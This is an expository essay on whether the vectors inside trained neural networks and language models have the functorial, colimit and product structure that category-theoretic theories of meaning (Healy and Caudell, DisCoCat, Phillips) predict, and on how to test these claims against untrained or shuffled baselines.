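# Whether trained neural networks have the category-theoretic structure that theories of meaning assume

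## Categories, functors, colimits and the vectors inside a network

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes objects through the connections between them. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane invented it in the early 1940s because they needed a precise way to compare the links mathematicians had built between topology, the study of abstract shapes, and algebra, the study of equations (Spivak, 2013, *Category Theory for Scientists (Old Version)*). It also applies to many other fields. Computer scientists use it to describe programs, and a few theories of meaning use it to describe concepts and how they combine.

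A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. It represents each word, sentence or image as long lists of numbers, called vectors. Language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, use words competently, so if category-theoretic theories of meaning are right, we might expect the models' vectors to have the structure those theories describe. Testing this requires some definitions from both category theory and machine learning.

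### Categories and functors

A category consists of objects and arrows, also called morphisms. Each arrow runs from one object to another, or back to the same one. Whenever one arrow ends where a second begins, the two have a specified composite, which is an arrow from the start of the first to the end of the second. Every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. Composition must also be associative, which means that in a chain of three arrows, the result is the same whether the first two or the last two are composed first. *Notes on Category Theory* (Perrone, 2019) gives this definition of a category.

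A small category of family relations has three objects, Child, Mother and Grandmother. One arrow, "has as mother", runs from Child to Mother, and another runs from Mother to Grandmother. Chaining them gives a third, "has as maternal grandmother", from Child to Grandmother. The three identity arrows complete the category, for six arrows in total.

So far there are no people in it. A parish register could supply them:

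| Child | Mother | Maternal grandmother |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dora | Fay |
| Ben | Dora | Fay |
| Carl | Eva | Gwen |

A second table lists the mothers and gives Fay as Dora's mother and Gwen as Eva's. A third lists the two grandmothers. Each object of the category now has a set of people, and each arrow has a function that takes a person in one table to a person in another.

This assignment is a functor, a map from one category to another that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and that preserves identities and chaining. Preserving chaining means that F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f), where g ∘ f means "first f, then g". Here the second category is that of sets, whose arrows are functions. *Functorial Data Migration* (Spivak, 2010) models the plan of a database's tables as a category, and the data in them as a functor from that category to sets.

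The plan must show which paths are equal. Spivak's example is a telephone, which is linked to a region by two paths, one through the area code of its number and the other through its physical location. The two paths must give the same region for a landline, but they need not for a mobile. A drawing with boxes and arrows looks the same in both cases, but in a category we can also declare two paths equal.

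Suppose now that a clerk enters Gwen as Ben's grandmother. Looking up Ben's mother and then her mother still gives Fay, so the direct column and the two-step lookup disagree. The register is no longer a functor, even though two of its three rows are right. Spivak's rule for databases also requires the declared equations to hold for every row.

The definition is strict, but it still admits some very uninformative functors. If every table contains only the entry "someone" and every lookup returns it, all the equations hold, but the register records nothing. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), a textbook by Brendan Fong and David Spivak, includes a similar functor among its first examples, which sends every path to a single identity arrow. The mere existence of a functor from a category of concepts into some space of vectors would therefore not be a discovery. It matters which functor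 it is and how many of the distinctions between concepts it preserves.

### Natural transformations

Two functors can start from the same category and end in the same category, just as two registers can cover the same relations. A natural transformation is a consistent way of turning the output of one functor into the output of the other. For example, a second register might group siblings, so that its child table has one row for Dora's children and one for Eva's. The translation from the first register sends Ana and Ben to the first row and Carl to the second, and leaves the older women unchanged. It is natural because translating first and looking up the mother first give the same result. Translating Ben and then looking up the mother gives Dora, and so does looking up Ben's mother and then translating her. If the second register merged Ben with Carl instead, no entry in its mother column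 could pass this check, because the merged row would need both Dora and Eva.

Natural transformations were the main purpose of the paper that introduced categories and functors, according to *Tight limits and completions from Dedekind-MacNeille to Lambek-Isbell* (2022). Perrone uses vector spaces to explain what "natural" means here. A vector space V has a dual, the space of linear functions that turn a vector of V into a number, and the dual has its own dual, called the double dual of V. If V has finitely many dimensions, all three spaces have the same number of dimensions, so V can be matched exactly with either of the others. Matching V with its dual requires choosing a set of coordinate axes, and a different choice can give a different match. No choice is needed for the double dual, because each vector v corresponds to the rule "evaluate the function at v". The difference matters for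 neural networks because researchers see a network's vectors as coordinates, and a correspondence that depends on the researcher's choice of axes is partly a product of that choice.

### Universal properties and colimits

If we glue the sets {a, b} and {b, c} together along the b they share, the obvious result is {a, b, c}. In category theory, we can explain why this is the right result without looking inside the sets. The first step is to state gluing as a problem: find a set Y, with a function from {a, b} to Y and a function from {b, c} to Y, such that both functions send b to the same element of Y.

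This problem has many solutions. One is the set {a, b, c}, with each letter going to itself. Another is a set with a single element, to which every letter goes. A third is {a, b, c, d}, where nothing goes to d. The colimit is the solution that has exactly one connecting function to every other solution, compatible with the functions already in place. The set {a, b, c} meets this condition. For any solution Y, the connecting function must send each letter to wherever that letter already goes in Y, so there is exactly one such function.

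The other two candidates fail for different reasons. There is no compatible function from the single-element set to {a, b, c}, because a and b have already merged and a function can't send one element to two places. There is always a compatible function from {a, b, c, d} to any other solution, but d can go to any element, so a solution with ten elements has ten such functions. Requiring a function to exist rules out candidates that have merged too much, but it would still accept {a, b, c, d} and larger sets with more leftover elements, which are ruled out by also requiring the function to be unique.

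A description of this kind is a universal property. It picks out an object as the best solution to a problem, meaning that every other solution factors through it in exactly one way. *Universal properties of spaces of generalized functions* (2024) proves in general that any two best solutions to the same problem are isomorphic. Suppose P and Q are both colimits of the same diagram. There is exactly one compatible arrow from P to Q and one from Q to P. Composing them gives a compatible arrow from P to itself. The identity of P is also such an arrow, and only one can exist, so the composite is the identity. The same reasoning applies to Q, so the two arrows undo each other and P and Q are isomorphic. *Foundations of Digital Circuits* (2025) states the result as "unique up to unique isomorphism", so {1, 2, 3} would serve as well as {a, b, c}, provided one keeps track of which letter became which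 number.

Without a specified shared part, the colimit of two sets is their coproduct, the disjoint union. For {a, b} and {b, c} it has four elements, since the two copies of b stay separate.

The form of a colimit depends on the category. The coproduct of two straight lines, treated as sets, is two separate lines. If the lines are treated as vector spaces, their coproduct is a plane, because it has to contain every sum of a vector from one line and a vector from the other. Perrone also points out that for finitely many vector spaces the coproduct is isomorphic to the product, the construction that results from reversing all the arrows. For sets the two differ, since the product of two sets consists of pairs. In an ordered collection, the colimit is the least upper bound, and the uniqueness condition holds automatically because there is at most one arrow between any two objects. The question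 of whether the vector for "red house" is a colimit of the vectors for "red" and "house" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the category.

Functors need not preserve colimits. Perrone's example is the functor that turns each set into the set of its subsets. It respects all chaining, but it does not preserve disjoint unions. Two separate sets of two elements have 4 subsets each, or 8 in total, while their disjoint union has 16, because it also has subsets with members from both sets. A network could likewise represent chains of relations faithfully and still have nothing like a colimit for its compounds, so evidence that it represents the chains is not evidence that it has the colimits.

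### The Yoneda idea

The best-known general result of category theory is the Yoneda lemma. It implies that the arrows out of an object determine it up to isomorphism, and so do the arrows into it. For the outgoing arrows, this means that if for every object S the arrows from X to S correspond one to one with the arrows from Y to S, and the correspondence respects chaining, then X and Y are isomorphic.

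Perrone illustrates this with directed graphs, which are dots joined by edges with a direction. The arrows between graphs are maps that keep every edge attached to its endpoints. Maps from a lone dot into a graph G correspond to the dots of G, and maps from a lone edge into G correspond to its edges. The lone dot also maps into the lone edge in two ways, as its start and as its end. Following either of these with a map from the lone edge into G gives the dot where the corresponding edge of G starts or ends. These maps alone are enough to recover the whole graph.

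The idea appeals to anyone who thinks a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and some theories of meaning build on it directly. Perrone compares it to a philosophical principle, the identity of indiscernibles, except that the lemma has a proof. The proof covers every category, so no measurement on a network could confirm or refute the lemma. The lemma also makes identity depend on the choice of arrows. If the only arrow between two words meant "is the same part of speech as", then "cat" and "theorem" would be isomorphic. Whether a network has suitable arrows remains an open question.

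### What a researcher reads from a network

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of d numbers for each token's position, where d is the width of the model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

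h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ. The attention term, Attn, brings in information from other positions in the text. The last term is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which applies the same nonlinear function at each position separately. Its input, h′_ℓ, is the sum of the first two terms. The running total is called the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the initial token vectors plus everything the layers so far have added.

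This formula contains two kinds of numbers. Weights are the entries of the matrices inside Attn and MLP, and they are the same for every text. Activations are the values that the network computes for a particular text. The weights start out random, and during training an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next token of its training texts. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Training leaves the formula as the designers wrote it, so an untrained network already turns every text into vectors by the same sequence of additions as a trained one.

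An internal representation is the vector of activations that a network computes for an input at a given layer. To obtain one, the researcher runs the network on a text and saves the activations at the chosen layer. These form a table with one row per token and d columns, which is how *StructLens* (2026) describes the state of a layer. One row, or an average of several, then stands for the word or phrase under study. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) also takes vectors from the outputs of the attention and MLP modules, as well as from the residual stream.

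Attention mixes information from the surrounding text into a word's vector, so "bank" has different vectors in a sentence about a river and a sentence about a loan. A researcher who wants one vector per concept has to pick a sentence or average over many. The researcher also has to choose a layer, because the vector changes from one layer to the next.

The numbers are hard to interpret by eye, so researchers use several tools. The logit lens feeds a vector from a middle layer into the network's final step to see which next token it would predict. A probe is a small classifier that the researcher trains to recover some property, such as grammatical structure, from the vectors. A trained lens falls between the two, because it first passes the vector through a translation step that the researcher has fitted. The number of fitted parameters in an ordinary trained lens grows with the square of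 the width, as Pettyjohn and colleagues note, and is nearly 17 million for a width of 4,096. They cut the number by up to 98.4 per cent by using a simpler translation step, whose parameters grow only in proportion to the width. A tool with many fitted parameters can also introduce structure that was not in the vectors.

Finding a vector pattern that works does not show that it is the only one. Barez and colleagues point out that although researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, other structures that matter for refusal may also exist. A universal property requires both existence and uniqueness, and this kind of finding shows only existence.

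### The question in precise form

Fix a category of concepts and relations before looking at the network. Let v(x) be the vector that a trained network computes for the concept x, at a stated layer and by a stated way of choosing the text. One can then ask:

- For each relation r, is there a single map T_r on vectors that takes v(x) to v(y) whenever r leads from x to y?
- When s follows r, does applying T_r and then T_s give the same result as the map for the composite relation?
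- Is the representation of a combined concept a colimit of the representations of its parts, with both existence and uniqueness, and in which category?
- Given two networks, is there a natural transformation from the representations in one to those in the other?

If these questions are taken literally, the answer to most of them will be no, because the definitions require exact equality, and two vectors of several thousand decimal numbers calculated in different ways are almost never equal. A useful answer has to include how far apart the vectors are, but category theory doesn't specify how close is close enough. Uniqueness is the hardest requirement to adapt, because once maps only have to fit approximately, any slight variation of a map that fits will also fit.

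A small error also means little by itself. A linear map on vectors of width 4,096 can match 1,000 pairs of words perfectly if the starting vectors are linearly independent, even when the pairs have been shuffled at random. The question is therefore which of these structures learned vectors have, exactly or how closely, and how much more of them the same test finds there than in shuffled pairs or an untrained network.

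## Turning a theory of meaning into a testable claim

Whether a network's vectors contain a colimit depends on the category, so a researcher needs a reason for choosing one. A theory of meaning can supply that reason because it specifies its objects and arrows. The engineers Michael Healy and Thomas Caudell take concepts as their objects. DisCoCat, a mathematical framework for the meaning of sentences, starts from grammatical types. The cognitive scientist Steven Phillips works with sets of symbols and mental states. None of these theories was originally developed to describe today's language models, so researchers have to translate each one into terms that apply to a network before they can test it.

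### Learning as the gluing of concepts

In *Neural Networks, Knowledge and Cognition*, Healy and Caudell (2004) explain learning as deriving colimits and limits in a category of concepts. Reversing all the arrows in the definition of a colimit gives the definition of a limit. In this model, a colimit combines concepts into a more specific one, and a limit extracts what several concepts have in common. Functors map the growing hierarchy of concepts into the network at each stage of learning.

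A concept here is a theory in the logician's sense, a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. An arrow from one theory to another replaces the symbols of the first with symbols of the second so that every axiom of the first becomes provable in the second. For example, the theory of points and lines has an arrow to the theory of line segments, which has an arrow to the theory of triangles. Chaining the two arrows gives a direct arrow from points and lines to triangles. *Ontologies and Worlds in Category Theory* (2006) treats the building of complex theories from simple ones as an operation on a hierarchy of such theories.

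Healy and Caudell's standard example comes from vision. In *Temporal Sequencing via Supertemplates* (2010), they ask how a network could represent a diamond made of two triangles, R and R′. A list of the parts is not enough, because two triangles can also lie side by side or touch at a corner. In the category of concepts, such a list is a diagram with two objects and no arrows between them. Its colimit is the coproduct, which describes two separate triangles and contains two unrelated copies of the notions of point and line, since nothing in the diagram identifies one copy with the other.

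To get the diamond, they add a third concept, a line segment L, and two arrows. The arrow s₁ sends L to one side of R, and s₂ sends L to one side of R′. Any concept that combines the triangles then needs an arrow τ₁ from the theory of R and an arrow τ₂ from the theory of R′, and these must satisfy

τ₁ ∘ s₁ = τ₂ ∘ s₂

L must become the same line whichever triangle one goes through, so the triangles share a side. Many concepts meet this condition, including a red diamond and a diamond with a third triangle attached. The colimit is the one with exactly one compatible arrow to each of the others. Here it is the plain diamond, which has the least information.

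The network must also be described as a category. An object is a node together with a range of output values, for example node 7 with an output between 0.8 and 1. An arrow is a set of connection paths from one node to another, with a range specified for every node on the way. Its instances are the states of the network in which all of those nodes have outputs within their ranges at the same time. Arrows compose by joining their paths end to end, and two arrows with the same start and end are equal if they have the same instances.

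A functor from concepts to this neural category sends the line segment, the two triangles and the diamond to four nodes with their ranges, and the arrows to connection paths. For a network that has learned the diamond, this leads to several predictions:

- Whenever the diamond's node is active, the nodes for both triangles and for the shared side are active too. Healy and Caudell require this of every arrow, and they assume connections that run back from the whole to the part to make it happen.
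- The route from the side to the diamond through R is active on exactly the same occasions as the route through R′.
- Two triangles that lie apart activate the triangle nodes but not the diamond node.
- Every other concept that includes two triangles joined in this way has exactly one compatible arrow from the diamond.

A probe that recovered "triangle" and "triangle" from the network's activations would establish none of the last three. Healy and Caudell (2017) make the same point about memory in *Episodic Memory via Spans and Cospans*. Suppose a network stores three stages of someone throwing a ball, and its cells for the person and the ball connect to all three. Healy and Caudell argue that these connections don't represent the fact that the person is the same throughout. To represent that fact, the network needs routes that commute, as they do for the shared side of the diamond.

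If no suitable functor exists for the concepts of interest, the network has what Healy and Caudell call a "knowledge representation deficit". But under their definitions, a network can avoid this deficit without representing those concepts, for two reasons. First, a functor can send many concepts to one object, and it can send concepts that the network does not represent to "compression objects". Without a limit on compression, it can send every concept to the same node, which makes it uninformative. Second, the analyst chooses the output ranges. If each range includes every value that a node can produce, every state of the network is an instance of every arrow, so all routes commute, even in a network with random weights. A fair test would specify which concepts must stay distinct and fix the output ranges before anyone looks at the activations.

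Healy, Caudell and Goldsmith (2008), in *A Model of Human Categorization and Similarity Based Upon Category Theory*, tested the colimit model on people. They used 16 line drawings of four types (saw, compass, spikes and star), each with three to six arms. They represented each drawing as the colimit of a diagram of simpler shapes. They scored the similarity of two drawings as the number of arrows their diagrams share, divided by the number of distinct arrows in the two diagrams combined. A three-armed saw and a four-armed saw share 39 of 53 arrows, which gives 0.74. A three-armed saw and three-armed spikes share 22 of 40, which gives 0.55.

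Fifty-three students rated all 120 pairs on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped nine who rated repeated pairs too inconsistently. For the remaining 44, the correlation between a student's ratings and the model's scores averaged 0.51. The correlation between two students' ratings averaged 0.55, so there was little room for any model to do better. But a much simpler model did just as well. It gave each drawing two numbers, one for its type and one for its arms, and used them to calculate the distance between drawings. The correlation between these distances and a student's ratings averaged 0.52 in absolute value.

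Healy and colleagues reply that they picked the two numbers ad hoc to capture the most obvious features, while the other scores came from a mathematical theory. But the diagrams also involved choices, and the researchers rejected plainer diagrams of the same drawings because those would have missed similarities in overall layout. Different diagrams can have the same colimit, and the score depends on which one the researcher draws. The score counts arrows in the diagram and never uses the colimit's universal property. Even a much better fit would therefore not have been evidence that people form colimits, and a good fit to a network would not be evidence that the network does.

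### A sentence as a calculation

DisCoCat is short for "categorical compositional distributional". The distributional part is the idea that a word's neighbours in text reveal its meaning. If "dog" occurs near "eat" six times, near "sleep" five times and near "run" seven times, its vector is (6, 5, 7). Such counts work well for single words, but most sentences are too rare to count. Grammar covers sentences no one has used before, but it doesn't show how similar "cat" and "dog" are. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark, 2010) combines the two by letting a sentence's grammar determine a calculation on the vectors of its words.

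The grammar they use is a pregroup, in which every word has a type and types can cancel. A noun has type n and a sentence has type s. A transitive verb has type nʳ s nˡ, which means that it becomes a sentence once it has a noun on its left and a noun on its right. The rules are that n nʳ cancels and nˡ n cancels. "John likes Mary" is therefore grammatical because its types reduce to s:

n (nʳ s nˡ) n → s nˡ n → s

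Each type now gets a vector space. A noun is a vector, and a transitive verb is a three-dimensional table of numbers, with one entry for each combination of a subject coordinate, a sentence coordinate and an object coordinate. (Mathematicians call the space of such tables a tensor product.) Each cancellation becomes an inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. In suitable coordinates, coordinate j of the sentence is

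sentence_j = Σ_{i,k} subject_i × verb_{ijk} × object_k

Coecke and colleagues work this out for a small world in which each man is a coordinate of one space and each woman a coordinate of another. Suppose that the men are Tom and John, the women are Ann and Mary, and a sentence has a single coordinate, 1 for true and 0 for false. Tom likes Ann, John likes Mary, and there is no other liking. The verb is then this table:

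| likes | Ann | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | 1 | 0 |
| John | 0 | 1 |

John and Mary are each represented by the vector (0, 1), in separate spaces. The sum has four terms, one for each cell of the table, and only the cell for John and Mary has nonzero subject and object coordinates. Its term is 1 × 1 × 1, so "John likes Mary" is true. For "Tom likes Mary", the only cell with both coordinates nonzero is the one for Tom and Mary, which contains 0, so that sentence is false.

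The framework contributes a method for calculating the truth value, which the table already contained. The two cancellations fix the calculation for every subject, transitive verb and object. They also put the result in the same space as the result for any other sentence, so sentences with different grammar can be compared. The verb can also have degrees. If "likes" is three quarters "loves" and one quarter "hates", the inner product of "John likes Mary" with "John loves Mary" is 3/4. With "John does not like Mary" it is 3/8, which Coecke and colleagues admit is higher than one would expect.

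Later work states the framework as a functor. For example, *Reasoning about Meaning in Natural Language with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (2014) uses a strongly monoidal functor to interpret the grammar in spaces of word vectors. "Strongly monoidal" means that the functor respects chaining and also matches two types placed side by side in the grammar with the tensor product of their spaces.

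For a trained network, the corresponding claim is that each transitive verb has a bilinear map (a function of two vectors that is linear in each) that turns the subject and object vectors into the network's vector for the sentence. The map has to work for noun pairs it was not fitted on. It also has to stay the same across constructions, so that the map fitted on "John likes Mary" predicts the vector for "John does not like Mary" once "does not" has its own map. This second requirement comes from the functor. A researcher who fits a new map for the verb in each construction tests only whether some bilinear map fits each one.

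The size of a verb's table makes the test difficult. In a language model of width 4,096, the vectors for "likes" and "John" each have 4,096 numbers. A DisCoCat table for "likes" at that width would have 4,096³ entries, about 69 billion, so the verb's vector can't contain it. Anything that works like such a table would have to come from the vector and the network's weights together, and the researcher would have to estimate it from examples. Compressing all the vectors to 50 dimensions reduces the table to 125,000 entries. That still leaves 2,500 adjustable numbers for each coordinate of the sentence's vector, enough in general to match 2,500 sentences perfectly, whatever their vectors are.

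### Systematic thought as a universal construction

In the small world of Tom, John, Ann and Mary, "Mary likes John" has no value, because the verb is defined only for subjects in the space of men. If all nouns share one space, any table that can be used to evaluate "John likes Mary" can also be used to evaluate "Mary likes John".

People seem to be like this too. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and can tell who the lover is in each case. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and in 1988 they used it to challenge neural networks as theories of the mind. A network might learn to represent both thoughts or only one. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a theory has to explain why the two abilities must come together, and a network that happens to have both does not explain this. They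 preferred the Language of Thought hypothesis, that the mind combines symbols according to rules, much as a language does.

The Language of Thought hypothesis also has difficulty meeting this demand. *A category theory perspective on the Language of Thought* (2024) reviews Ken Aizawa's 2003 objection that having symbols and rules does not guarantee systematicity. The rules must produce every needed combination, and the hypothesis assumes that they do without explaining why. Brian McLaughlin replied in 2009 that this assumption is part of the hypothesis's core, not an addition made to save it.

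In *A category theory principle for cognitive science*, Phillips (2021) argues that universal constructions can meet the demand because they explain "why, not just how" cognition is systematic. The construction for "John loves Mary" is the product of the set {John, Mary} with itself. This product is a set P with two functions, called projections, one giving the lover and the other the beloved. For any set Z whose elements also each have a lover and a beloved, there must be exactly one function from Z to P that preserves both.

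This condition forces P to have four elements, one for each pair. If P lacks the pair (Mary, John), and Z is a set with a single element whose lover is Mary and whose beloved is John, then no function from Z to P preserves those roles. If P has two copies of (John, Mary), an element of Z with that lover and beloved can map to either copy, so the function is not unique. A mind that has the product can therefore represent Mary loving John, and it can recover the lover and the beloved from every pair.

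The mathematics is correct, but it applies only to a mind that has built the product. It leaves open why a mind, or a network, would build the product instead of stopping at three pairs. *A category theory perspective on the Language of Thought* answers by comparing the process to gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Every rival construction has an arrow to the universal one, so following the arrows leads to the best solution and cannot end at a worse one. The comparison does not carry over to real training, because gradient descent reduces errors on the training texts. If those texts never mention Mary loving John, reducing the errors may do little to make the network represent that pair. Whether a trained network has the product is an empirical question, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would still want to know why training had to produce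 that result.

The choice of sets also matters. A product of people with people contains every pair of people in both orders, while a product of readers with books contains John reading *Ulysses* but not *Ulysses* reading John. That seems right, but whoever chooses the sets has already decided which combinations belong together. The product also leaves out the verb, since the pairs are the same for "loves" and "hates".

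The theory predicts that a single map recovers the lover from a network's vector for any "loves" sentence and a second map recovers the beloved, even for combinations absent from the training texts. It also predicts uniqueness, meaning that the two names determine the rest of the representation. Taken literally, uniqueness is almost certainly false of language models, because "John loves Mary" and "Mary is the one John loves" have the same lover and beloved but different words, and a model has to keep track of words to predict text. A researcher would have to specify beforehand which part of the vector should represent the relation, and test uniqueness only there.

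### Describing a network and designing one

These theories have different purposes, so a negative result would mean something different for each. DisCoCat is a design. Its users choose the categories for grammar and meaning, and *Towards logical negation for compositional distributional semantics* (2020) states that the two are "chosen to have the same abstract structure". Coecke and colleagues set the meanings of "does" and "not" by hand and left a practical implementation for later. If a language model failed the bilinear test, researchers could still use DisCoCat to build systems, as they have done with its successor, DisCoCirc. The failure would refute only the further claim that ordinary training arrives at the same design.

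Phillips's theory tries to explain a property of human minds. A network without the categorical product would be a poor model of people in this respect, but it would not be evidence against the explanation. *What theoretical horizon for cognition?* goes further and presents construction by universal property as the unifying principle of a meta-theory of cognition. It is hard to see what measurement could count against a claim that general.

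Healy and Caudell offer their theory as a tool both for analysing existing networks and for designing new ones, and much of their practical work is design. In *Applying Category Theory to Improve the Performance of a Neural Architecture*, Healy, Olinger and colleagues took ART-1, a network that stores learned templates and matches inputs against them, and added parts that represent limits. The network sorted the pixels of a camera image by their intensities in ten optical bands. Healy and Caudell report that such changes improved performance in a class of applications. This supports the theory as a guide to design, but it counts against the idea that networks acquire the structure unaided, because if adding limits by hand helped, ART-1 had not learned to do the same work without them.

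The descriptive claim in Healy and Caudell's *The Neural Representation of Concepts at the Sensor Level* (2016) is that a properly functioning network has an accompanying concept representation. If having the representation is part of what "properly functioning" means, no network can be a counterexample. The claim becomes testable if proper functioning is measured separately, for example by how reliably the network tells a diamond from two triangles that lie apart. A network that does this well but has no node or pattern with the predicted connections would be a counterexample.

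Tai-Danae Bradley, John Terilla and Yiannis Vlassopoulos describe text itself, using pieces of text as objects and the probabilities of their continuations in place of ordinary arrows.

### When the choice of category decides the result

A claim about structure can be true for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. In the simplest case, a researcher takes 1,000 words as the objects of a category with only identity arrows and claims that a model's vectors form a functor on it. Because the category has no other arrows to map, any function from the words to the objects of another category defines a functor, including one that picks vectors at random.

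Adding arrows gives the claim content, and how much depends on which arrows they are. Healy and colleagues illustrate this with two categories whose objects are the positive whole numbers. The first has an arrow from n to m whenever n is less than or equal to m, and the second has one only when n divides m. Adding 1 to every number is a functor from the first category to itself, because it keeps the numbers in order, but it is not a functor from the second to itself, because 2 divides 4 but 3 does not divide 5. The result of a test therefore depends on the arrows, so a report that specifies only the objects, such as "the numbers" or "the words", is incomplete.

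A claim can also be empty because the target category has too few arrows. A diagram commutes when all routes with the same start and end compose to the same arrow, so if there is at most one arrow between any two objects, every diagram commutes. Coecke and colleagues note that in such a category every equation between arrows is "trivially satisfied".

This can happen with a network's vectors without anyone noticing. Let the arrow from one vector to another be the difference between them. In the parish register, Ana's mother is Dora and Dora's mother is Fay, so the two steps add up like this:

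(v(Dora) − v(Ana)) + (v(Fay) − v(Dora)) = v(Fay) − v(Ana)

The composite always equals the direct arrow, because v(Dora) cancels. This is true even of random vectors, so finding that "has as mother" composes correctly with itself would not be evidence about the network. The claim can be tested only if the same map has to work for every pair in the relation. The difference that leads from Ana to Dora would then also have to lead from Carl to Eva, which it does not do for random vectors.

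DisCoCat ran into a version of this problem. *From Logical to Distributional Models* (Preller, 2014) shows that if a functor from a freely generated pregroup into vector spaces turns side-by-side types into tensor products, it can map types only to one-dimensional spaces. This happens because a pregroup has at most one arrow between any two types.

*What is Applied Category Theory?* (2018) explains the reason using the string a aʳ a, where a is a type. The first two types cancel, which leaves a, and another rule of the grammar expands a back into a aʳ a. This round trip is an arrow from an object to itself, and it must be the identity because there is only one such arrow. The functor must therefore send it to the identity on the corresponding space of tables. But if the space for a has two or more dimensions, it contains two perpendicular nonzero vectors, e₁ and e₂. The cancelling step takes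 their inner product, so it sends e₁ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ e₁ to zero, and no linear map can recover the original from zero. A one-dimensional space has no such pair of vectors, but all nouns in it are multiples of a single vector, so "cat" and "theorem" could differ only by a number.

The repair is to give the grammar more arrows. "Men and women whom I like" can mean that I like only the women or that I like both, and a pregroup merges the two derivations because they start and end at the same types. Preller replaced the pregroup with a free compact closed category, which keeps different derivations apart. Functors from this larger category can map types to spaces of any finite dimension. In one family of Preller's models, sentences get a two-dimensional space with one direction for true and another for false. Anyone who tests a language model for a functor from grammar must also choose which category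 to use as the source. With the plain pregroup, the network would fail the test, however well it handled grammar, unless its noun vectors all lay on one line.

The last problem is that any two vector spaces with the same finite number of dimensions are isomorphic. A claim about the spaces alone therefore holds equally for a trained model of width 4,096, an untrained model of that width, and a list of rainfall measurements from 4,096 weather stations. Coecke and colleagues also found bare vector spaces "too degenerate" for grammar, because swapping two spaces in a tensor product gives an isomorphic space, while word order matters in a sentence. In their 2010 version they therefore paired every space with a grammatical type.

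A network's content lies in which vector it assigns to each word. Category theory can include this information, because a vector in a space V is equivalent to a linear map from the real numbers to V. If these maps are added as arrows, an isomorphism between two networks has to send the vector for "cat" in one to the vector for "cat" in the other. This requirement is weak when there are fewer words than dimensions, because a linear map can usually match the two sets of vectors even if the words are shuffled. Allowing only maps that preserve inner products is much stricter. If the vectors for "cat" and "dog" point in almost the same direction in one network and are perpendicular in the other, no such map can match both words.

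A researcher who fixes the arrows, output ranges and relevant parts of the vectors in advance can derive the following predictions from the theories for a network with ordinary training. The published theories do not make these predictions about language models.

| Theory | Objects | Arrows | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and Caudell | Concepts, as logical theories; in the network, nodes with output ranges | Truth-preserving translations between theories; in the network, sets of connection paths | A combined concept has its own node or pattern, both routes from a shared part to it are active on the same occasions, and it has exactly one compatible arrow to every richer concept | A network that reliably tells joined triangles from separate ones, but whose routes coincide no more often than in an untrained network |
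| DisCoCat (Coecke and colleagues) | Grammatical types; in the network, spaces of word and sentence vectors | Grammatical derivations; in the network, linear maps | One bilinear map per transitive verb predicts the vectors of sentences with new noun pairs, and the same map works in other constructions | Predictions for new sentences that are no better than with shuffled sentence vectors, or verbs that need a new map for each construction |
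| Phillips | Sets of symbols or mental states; in the network, sets of vectors | Functions between the sets, including one projection for each role | One map per role recovers the right name from every combination, and the names fix the part of the vector that represents the relation | Role maps that fail on combinations absent from training, or large differences in that part between sentences with the same names in the same roles |

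## Structure that comes from the architecture, not from training

A category-theoretic claim about a trained network can be true because of the network's architecture (the number and width of its layers and the calculation each one performs) or because of the weights that training produced. A claim that follows from the architecture alone is also true of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, so its truth is not evidence that training produces the structure that theories of meaning describe.

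For example, take a transformer in which every position can read every other, and leave out the positional encodings, the numbers that normally tell the network where each token stands. Reordering the tokens and then running the network gives the same vectors as running the network and then reordering its outputs. Mahadevan (2025), in *Topos Theory for Generative AI and LLMs*, draws this as a commuting square, with the equation

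f(XP) = f(X)P

Here f is the network, X is the table of token vectors with one column per token, and P reorders the columns. The equation holds for any weights, so a researcher who tested it in a trained model and got a perfect score would learn only about the model's design.

### Categories built from networks

Pugh, Grundy and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors*, extend Spivak's description of databases as functors by treating a neural network as a kind of database. They turn an architecture into a formal theory, which is a list of data types, operations and axioms. A model of the theory in the category of sets is any choice of sets and functions that satisfies the axioms. For a feed-forward network, the theory contains floating-point arithmetic (the rounded arithmetic that computers use), the activation function, and constants for the weights, but does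 not fix their values. Pugh and colleagues prove that the models of this theory in the category of sets are the networks with that architecture. Composing such a model with a suitable functor gives a table of the network's outputs for every possible input.

A layer with two inputs and one output has two weights and a constant term. In 16-bit arithmetic each of the three has 65,536 possible bit patterns, so the theory has about 281 trillion models. Training produces one of them, and the theorem does not distinguish it from the rest.

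An architecture can still contain information about the data it is meant to process. Pugh and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis about the structure of that data. In a convolutional layer, which is common in image networks, the designers force the weights to be the same at every position, and the theory can express this constraint with extra axioms. Because of the constraint, shifting the image shifts the layer's response, apart from effects at the edges. The designers built in this useful structure, and it is present even when the weights are random.

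Villani and McBurney (2024), in *The Topos of Transformer Networks*, look for a difference between transformers and older designs. They start with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit that computes ReLU(x − 2y) outputs 1 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the input (1, 3). The calculation first determines whether the unit is active, then applies a linear function, which is x − 2y if the unit is active and zero if it isn't. Attention also has two steps, but the first chooses from a much larger set of linear functions. It calculates from the text how much each position should take from every other, and the second step applies the resulting linear function to the same text.

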